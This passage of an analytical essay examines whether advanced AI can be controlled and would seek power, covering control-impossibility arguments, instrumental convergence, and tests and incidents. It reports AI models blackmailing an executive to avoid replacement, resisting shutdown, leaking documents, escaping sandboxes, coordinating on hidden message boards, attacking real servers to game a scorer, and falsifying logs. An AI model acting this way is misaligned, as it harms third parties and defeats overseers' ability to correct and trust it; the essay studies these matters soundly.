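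The example shows a trade-off between autonomy and safety. A car that obeys every order literally is only as safe as the orders. Giving the car more judgement protects the passenger from her own mistakes, but it leaves her with less control and exposes her to the car's mistakes. If the car's reasoning is far beyond hers, she also cannot tell whether its judgement is good. Yampolskiy infers that no form of control gives people both full authority and full safety.

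He also argues that perfect obedience is logically impossible. If an AI is ordered to disobey and it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. The argument is sound, but it doesn't matter for controlling AI in practice, because nobody needs a machine that can carry out a contradictory order.

The larger argument has a similar weakness, because showing that control can't be complete doesn't show that it can't be sufficient. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. That is surely correct, but people don't have complete control of a horse or an airliner either. Nor do they need to predict everything a system does to limit it. A chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, or she could play as well as it does,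 but she can be sure that the move will be legal.

*Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, an online essay, also argues from a trade-off between control and safety. One reader made a related objection to it, writing that the essay examines two extremes and dismisses everything between them without supporting the claim that nothing in between could work. The same objection applies to the car example. Most passengers would be content with a car that pulls over safely when they ask, even though this is neither full control nor full safety.

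Yampolskiy's supporters can reply that "enough" control means something different for a superintelligence. Airliners became safe because engineers studied thousands of crashes, but a single escape by a superintelligence might leave nobody to study it. If one failure is irreversible, enough control may have to be very nearly full control. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the dispute empirical. The degree of control needed depends on what the system can reach and whether people could recover from a failure, and no theorem determines either.

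### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he sets a more useful standard than full control. "Meaningful human control", as he defines it, has five parts:

- *comprehensibility*: people can understand what the system is doing;
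- *goal modification*: they can change what it aims at;
- *behavioural boundaries*: they can set limits that it keeps to;
- *decision override*: they can reverse its decisions;
- *emergency shutdown*: they can turn it off.

Aguirre argues that superintelligence would defeat this kind of control for three reasons. One is that control is adversarial and would set people against a faster, more strategic and more capable system. He expects people to lose regardless of the initial constraints.

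This assumes that the system resists control, which needs a separate argument. Russell proposes to prevent resistance by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a machine has a plan that, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Going ahead has an expected value of 0, and switching itself off also has a value of 0. If the machine lets an owner who knows the plan's value decide, the plan goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so the expected value is 5. The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner in charge of the switch. But this incentive disappears once the machine is certain that its plan is good, and it weakens if the owner often decides badly, as a superintelligence might have good reason to believe.

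Aguirre's next reason applies even to a perfectly aligned system. He imagines a human chief executive whose fast-growing company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. As Jack Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but cannot wait weeks for each answer, so they find ways to bypass her until the company practically runs itself. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

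The analogy is persuasive about comprehensibility and decision override. The executive can sign whatever her staff put in front of her, but she has no time to understand it, and her corrections arrive long after the decisions have taken effect. The analogy is weaker for boundaries and shutdown, because she can arrange those in advance. She could require her signature on every payment above a certain size and keep the only key to the power supply. She could also slow the company down, just as people choose how many chips an AI system runs on and how long it must wait for approval.

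*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) even argues that mandatory delays constrain a superintelligence more than they constrain slower agents. A 24-hour wait for approval adds about a quarter to a job that takes a person 100 hours, but it makes the same job take 25 times as long for a machine that could do it in one hour. The paper adds that a new system would start with the knowledge available at the time and could learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow. But it acknowledges that none of this would stop an agent that got around the approval process and acted before anyone could respond. Companies would also have an obvious reason to remove the delay, since it wastes most of the speed they paid for.

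Aguirre's remaining reason is social. Companies and countries race each other, save money by delegating decisions to machines, and may lose track of systems that spread on their own. These pressures can defeat even good methods of control. People could change them, however, so they do not make control impossible in principle.

Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be technically possible, through formally verified systems whose capabilities developers expand slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His institute's newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), likewise limits his conclusion to "the current development path". The argument in *Control Inversion* is therefore conditional, which makes it much stronger. It gives reasons to think that $p_3$ is high if developers carry on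 as they are, but leaves open that $p_3$ could be lower if they changed course.

### Requisite variety

The slow executive lacks requisite variety, one of the conditions for control that Chin and colleagues list. To meet this condition, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this as a law in 1956.

Suppose that a greenhouse can become too hot, too cold, too dry or too damp. The gardener has a vent, a heater, a hose and a dehumidifier, and each one corrects one of the four problems. With all four tools she can always bring the greenhouse back to the same good condition. If she loses two of them, she cannot, however cleverly she uses the others. When a given response has a different result for each disturbance, the number of outcomes $V_O$ that the regulator must put up with is at least

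$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}$$

where $V_D$ is the number of disturbances and $V_R$ the number of responses. Here $4/2 = 2$, so at least two outcomes remain possible, and only one of them can be the one she wants.

A superintelligence could presumably do far more kinds of things than people have responses for. *The Verification Gap* goes further, citing a later theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The essay infers that safety checks must be as complex as the systems they check.

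That doesn't follow, because a model can be much simpler than the thing it represents. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. Ashby's law also requires different responses only for disturbances that need them. Cutting the power is a single response that stops every kind of misbehaviour by a machine with no other source of electricity.

People can also reduce the variety they have to respond to. A greenhouse roof keeps out the rain, so the gardener needs no response to it. An AI system that can only answer "yes" or "no" has two possible outputs, however much thought goes into choosing between them. This restriction, called boxing, has a weak point, which is that somebody will act on the answers. If an engineer asks whether to build a machine and the answer is "yes", the machine may bring back all the variety that the box kept out. Nick Bostrom, whose survey of control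 methods Alfonseca and colleagues summarise, argues that even a minimal channel of communication cannot fully guarantee safety.

Ashby's law therefore suggests that control involves a trade-off, not that it is impossible. People can control a system that has more variety than they do by limiting what it can affect, but those limits also remove much of its usefulness.

### States and companies

People already direct organizations that are more capable than any individual. Corporations, like robots, fit Russell's definition of an agent as something that perceives and acts. A board of directors can tell a company to build an airliner, though no individual could design one. Civilian ministers command armies that could quickly overthrow them. These arrangements would be impossible if a less capable party could never control a more capable one.

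The usual answer is that institutions are made of people. An army works at human speed, so a minister has time to notice a plot. Its orders pass through officers who can refuse them, resign or talk to a journalist. The officers have families, want their pensions and fear prison, and the minister understands these motives because his own are similar. An organisation of AI systems might have none of these features. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) expects superintelligent systems to run hundreds of times faster than people and to form larger and more effective groups than humans do. If those groups consisted of copies of one model, a fault in one copy might be present in all of them, and perhaps none would dissent.

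This answer makes the comparison much less reassuring, but some ways of controlling an institution don't rely on human nature. A bank can require two signatures for a large transfer whether the signatories are people or machines. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do. A small, simple program can check a mathematical proof that no human could have found. Where a check like this exists, a weaker party can hold a stronger one to account. No such check exists for questions such as whether an economic policy will turn out well in twenty years, so people would have to trust the machine on those, much as shareholders trust managers.

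Such trust has a mixed historical record. Armies have overthrown many governments, and those that survived often depended more on their soldiers' willingness to obey than on their own strength. Whether people could rely on AI systems in the same way depends on what those systems would be trying to achieve.

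## Would capable AI systems seek power by default?

Many people who expect a loss of control think almost any very capable AI system would seek power. They argue that we can predict this without knowing the system's goals, because power helps with almost any goal. If they are right, people who held power or might interfere would be in the system's way, and it could come into conflict with them even if its developers hadn't built it to be malicious.

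### Intelligence, goals and means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed in 2008 that AI systems built for very different purposes would share certain basic drives. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into two theses.

The *orthogonality thesis* holds, with some caveats, that an agent's intelligence can vary independently of its final goals, the things it values for their own sake. A system could be brilliant at chemistry, strategy and persuasion and use all of these skills to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build such a system. But it does imply that a machine clever enough to be dangerous wouldn't necessarily see what is right and do it.

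*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An AI built to make paperclips would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it no longer wanted to. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet, people included, into computers to help it prove a mathematical conjecture.

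The philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. More money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can also pursue some power without pursuing a catastrophic amount, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world. A prediction of AI takeover depends on the claim that many capable agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments support only weaker claims.

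### A theorem about shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always makes the moves that bring it the most reward over time. One state can represent shutdown, which the agent can't leave.

In a simple case, the agent can either shut down, and so reach one end state, or continue and settle in any of $k$ other end states. Only the end state matters to it. Suppose that the rewards of all $k+1$ end states come independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties practically never happen. Each end state then has the same chance of being the best one. Shutdown is the best with probability $1/(k+1)$, which gives

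$$P(\text{continuing is optimal}) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This is 75% if there are three other end states and 99% if there are 99.

The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Take any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assign them to shutdown and three other end states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six of the 24 orders, so the agent does best to avoid shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of environments, at least half of all reorderings favour avoiding shutdown, whatever the starting rewards. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share to three-quarters for a small environment like this one, with three alternatives to shutdown.

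Turner and colleagues also apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but letting the score reward anything. A player who walks into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of other end states, so most ways of scoring the game make it best to stay alive. The agent in the theorem avoids shutdown because it can usually get more reward by staying on, not because it fears death. This answers critics who thought that the worry about AI and shutdown came from projecting human instincts onto machines.

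Power here means, roughly, the reward an agent could expect from a given state onwards, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and one that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3. In Bales's terms, this is power to achieve things, not power over others.

So the theorem falls far short of showing that an agent that avoids shutdown would also try to take over. If the 99 other end states are 99 ways of arranging a bookshelf, the agent has a reason to stay on until it has arranged the books, but no reason to raise an army. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

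### Goals out of a hat

The 99% figure also depends on how we count the end states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If there are $k$ ordinary end states and Dreamland contributes $m$ more, the probability that continuing is optimal falls to $k/(k+m)$. With three ordinary end states and 97 in Dreamland, it is 3%, so the same reasoning that predicted an agent would resist shutdown now predicts that it will enter Dreamland.

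A defender can reply that any sensible agent would notice that the 97 states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting, since the number of states outside Dreamland would then be as poor a guide to what an agent would choose as the number inside it.

A more basic objection is that developers don't draw an AI system's goals at random. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of the reasoning. If a space contains far more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope attack a version about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share people's aims while it plans to escape or gain power. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than honest systems because schemers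 can have almost any goal, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never work. Of all the possible networks that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples, because training doesn't pick a network at random from all those that fit.

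Defenders reply that networks do well on new examples partly because researchers spent years finding methods that help them do so, and that nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming. Before those methods existed, someone might reasonably have expected networks to do badly on new examples.

Thorstad illustrates the point about goals with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of reassigning his values among the options would make him a criminal. But adding those options doesn't make him more likely to become one, because nothing in his upbringing shuffled his values.

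Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, has also become a critic of such arguments. After reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, he wrote a memo rejecting the prominent counting arguments and describing the alignment field as partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas".

Even if many possible goals are bad, a bad goal isn't necessarily probable. That isn't evidence that training selects good goals, though. The theorem's original paper notes that designers do try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that never favour harmful power-seeking.

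### How much convergence is left?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Such an agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and keeping its options open. Gallow does not think it would also be biased towards seeking power. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that taking power from people might even close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

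Some readers objected to how Gallow distributes probability over possible desires. He replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked which one they would prefer. That's a fair question, because anyone who calls power-seeking likely for "most" goals needs some way of measuring "most".

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. But before the change, the agent still has the goal and can foresee that dropping it will make achieving it less likely. That seems to give the agent at least some reason to prevent the change.

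In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful defence of convergence, responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He considers agents that always choose the option with the highest expected value for them, and treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

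Survival roughly fits this pattern. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, or it can act to get a different one. This comparison doesn't require counting end states.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be unclear which option gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can rule one of them out and leave the other three equally likely, or it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. Tarsney shows that the better choice depends on what sort of goals the agent has. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and an agent that is hard to please values one at 1 and three at 0. Their expected values are:

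| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants its one good outcome. No ranking by "power" can predict both choices, so we need to know something about an agent's goals to predict what it will do.

Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents with different goals will seek power becomes much stronger when they could gain something near absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he considers could do better than absolute power, whatever it wanted. Most of them would be tempted by something close to it, unless they were already very well off or getting it would require large sacrifices. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can dominate and trying to is risky,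 the prediction may be of little use.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to seek human extinction. States seek power too, but they don't usually destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in other states. How much an AI system would care about humans depends on what it learns in training.

### What does training instil?

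Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think current training methods will almost certainly give AI systems the wrong goals. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sex and sugar rather than the goal of leaving descendants. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners.

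Training rewards a model for how it behaves, and many different inner drives could produce the same good behaviour. A drive that leads the model to do what its developers intend during training might produce very different behaviour once the system has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence with alien preferences formed in this way would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

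Small-scale failures of this kind are well documented. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot had learned the wrong lesson from a sound reward. So had an agent Thorstad describes, which collected keys but ignored the chests they opened. In another of his cases, the reward itself was wrong, and an agent rewarded for minimising the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered learned to put a bucket over its head.

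Thorstad doubts that failures like these will scale up to catastrophe, since many of them involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

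This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what would guide its actions. A person can explain why theft is wrong and still steal. Similarly, OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking Hugging Face, but they did it anyway.

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI systems may end up with values close to human ones if they learn values as well as they learn faces. She is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one of them could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, the best future might be a single perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but while a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, a network that has learned from many photographs hardly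 ever does. She adds that AI systems' values needn't be perfect, since people's own values differ.

Grace sees an important exception. A system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the intended values until it was free to pursue others, which could be almost anything. The analogy with faces helps little here, because anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but a system that pretended well would behave just as its developers wanted. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether training produces such systems and whether developers could tell.

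The evolutionary analogy doesn't settle that question. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on extended metaphor and offering no theory that data could refute. Developers can also do things evolution couldn't, such as test a model for a particular fault and retrain it. But testing helps only if it reveals the fault, and retraining might teach a deceptive model to hide better. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that a system's goals match its rewards, but it doesn't show how much they will differ.

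Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic people in the field, but they don't claim that catastrophe is inevitable. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

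### When would a takeover be worth attempting?

An AI system with the wrong goals might still leave people in charge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the other conditions that would have to hold for it to seek power in the way people fear.

- **Agency:** The system makes plans and carries them out consistently, and the plans it considers include ones for seizing power.
- **Motivation:** It cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
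- **Incentives:** Seizing power looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects developers, by default, to build AI that meets the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them. Companies want AI that can complete a week-long project or run a business, and such work takes planning and an interest in results. He is less sure how far ahead these systems will plan. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to steal extra computing power, even if that would help.

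Grace was more doubtful about agency. She described a system made of a huge number of "if this happens, do that" reflexes. It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do so, or seeking control of anything beyond the house. She also thought customers might prefer such predictable systems, and imagined an economy in which people mostly wanted tools like GPT and DALL-E, an image generator. Such an economy seems less likely now that companies compete to sell agents. Her point about short-term goals has held up better. Someone who only wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess.

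For incentives, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to consider how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. Let $q$ be her chance of success, $A$ the value of the money, $I$ her aversion to what she must do to get it, $F$ the value of failing and $S$ the value of staying honest. Roughly, theft pays by her own lights if

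$$q(A-I) + (1-q)F > S$$

Suppose that $A = 30$, $I = 5$, $F = -50$ and $S = 10$. With an even chance of success, the left side is −12.5, so she stays honest. Theft would be worthwhile only if her chance of success were above 80%. Her employer can deter her by paying her more or improving its security. She is also less likely to steal if her parents taught her not to.

People could influence an AI system in similar ways, even if they failed to give it perfect values. Carlsmith thinks alignment debates focus too much on extremes, where people either trust a system with unlimited power or assume it has the worst possible motives and try to block everything it might do. Human societies rely on a mixture of decent motives and limited opportunities.

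The calculation changes if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Then $q$ is close to 1 and the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are also many easy ways to take over, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. In the example, even the employee would steal if success were certain, because 25 is more than 10. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on this assumption.

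Grace questions whether intelligence brings such an advantage. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any one person would therefore not automatically outdo a whole society. This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system, but a much weaker one against a takeover by many copies working together. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity knows.

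Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress would give the first superintelligent agent a decisive advantage, but he doesn't consider it obvious. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard that agent, and rival developers would have powerful systems of their own. But those systems might cooperate with the one they were guarding or rebel separately. He therefore expects the default path to lead to a world where people keep power only if AI systems don't try to take it or efforts to stop them succeed.

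### The version that survives

These objections refute the strongest version of the claim, that almost any capable AI would try to take over. That version treats an AI's goals as if nobody had chosen or trained them, and it assumes that a takeover would be easy. The objections don't refute the narrower claim that an AI agent has a reason to take power from people if its long-term goals conflict with theirs. Such an agent will probably act on that reason if it expects to succeed easily and doesn't care much about the harm.

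In the chain of four claims, then, convergence alone doesn't make $p_2$, the probability of conflicting aims, close to 1. The value of $p_2$ depends on what training does to real systems, and arguments from evolution or from pictures of faces can only suggest what to look for.

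## What have AI systems done in tests and incidents?

Most early evidence about how AI systems behave when their goals conflict with people's came from staged tests. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the computers of real organisations. The tests are easier to interpret because researchers can change one thing at a time, but the incidents happened without anyone trying to provoke them.

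### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the researchers told the model to serve American interests. The model then found emails showing that the company was moving away from that goal. They also showed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model that day with a system with the opposite goal. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

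Most of the models threatened at least some of the time to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement. The researchers also ran a version in which they gave the model no goal, and its replacement had the same priorities as the company. These are the blackmail rates for six of the models, each tested 100 times in each version:

| Model | Assigned goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
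|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. GPT-4.1 apparently used blackmail to serve its assigned goal, because it stopped when it no longer had one. Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed Kyle whether or not it had an assigned goal. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so their removal must be bad for it.

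In another version, nothing threatened the model's position, but the company's new strategy conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and a supposed rival asked for confidential documents. Every model still leaked them, at rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others.

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do such things in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two of their own models misbehave more. They also ruled out gentler options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any, and Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use at the time.

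The models may also have suspected that the scenario was fictional. In 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test, and in 55.1% of those where it concluded that the situation was real. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they are playing along with an obvious test. But Anthropic acknowledges that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

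Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still very high for something it had been told not to do.

### Ignoring a shutdown

A simpler experiment seemed to show AI systems trying to stay switched on. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

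The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that unclear instructions explain much of the original result. The models were told to finish the maths and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it, so they had to guess which instruction took priority. The team then told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. All resistance disappeared, even when the team added that the models would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished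 the maths, though models trying to survive should have resisted then too.

So the experiment provides little evidence of a survival drive, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a model might avoid being shut down only because it has a task to finish, in this case some maths. The DeepMind result is encouraging because it shows that a clear instruction can override this behaviour, at least in today's models, although whoever writes the instruction still has to anticipate the problem.

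Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophe from these results. Nobody would have been hurt if the models had continued, and a model that ignores a shutdown during a quiz might accept one if continuing would kill people. The study also used a single task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models.

One of Anthropic's scenarios gives some reason to doubt this. In a setup that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, a model could prevent its replacement by cancelling an emergency alert and leaving an executive to die. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled the alert more than half of the time.

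Models may also act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They suggest that models may be copying human concern for others from their training data, or may have a more general aversion to harming other agents. The goal of completing its own task doesn't obviously explain why a model would do this.

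Developers have tried to train such behaviour away. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that they had trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting. The models then acted covertly much less often but did not stop completely. They also became more likely to detect that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

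### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including one it had built only for internal research. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from the rest of the network, where it had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that protect its public products.

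Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI had not meant the agents to communicate, but some that were stuck found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service, and others found the messages and replied.

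METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a Redwood Research staff member, estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Agents used previously unknown security flaws to get out onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers.

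The agents did all this to pass a test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their score.

The transcripts published in August suggest that at least some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong, although Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they may not have considered their actions cheating. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it served the goal. Another stopped because it didn't want to harm real infrastructure, then resumed when a fellow agent posted the word "GO", which it took as permission. Others refused to join, and one of them called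 the attack "clearly unethical".

This partly answers the question of what training instils. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly tried to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the systems around them. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes showed the same kind of failure, but these agents were able to break into another company.

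The agents' cooperation also made them more dangerous. They divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might help the group. In an Anthropic study of AI "organisations", teams of agents likewise produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

### How OpenAI lost control, and regained it

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the details. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the hacking tests but decided they didn't need to stop the tests. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service in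 early July, OpenAI repaired it and wiped the board, apparently without understanding what the board was for. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though it doesn't know why they ended. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, when a security alert led it to begin shutting down the tests. The next day it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face and took its first containment measures. The agents had been on the internet, on and off, for 11 days.

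METR's account is independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings or its repairs. They also found that the agents under investigation had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, again to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained small falsifications. Even these are worrying, because investigating an incident requires accurate records.

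### Real targets mistaken for a test

The attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its model Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, the internet was available, and Claude did not have to escape from anything to use it. When Claude couldn't reach its fictional target, or spotted another way in, it attacked real systems as though they were part of the exercise.

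The three versions of Claude involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised that it was inside a real company's systems but didn't stop. Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software online and noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and published the software. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the hosting site's own security removed it. The newest version, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

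Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of how they began, since anyone told that everything is a simulation might attack a real computer by mistake, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 behaved as it did after recognising the mistake. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, regardless of what it believed.

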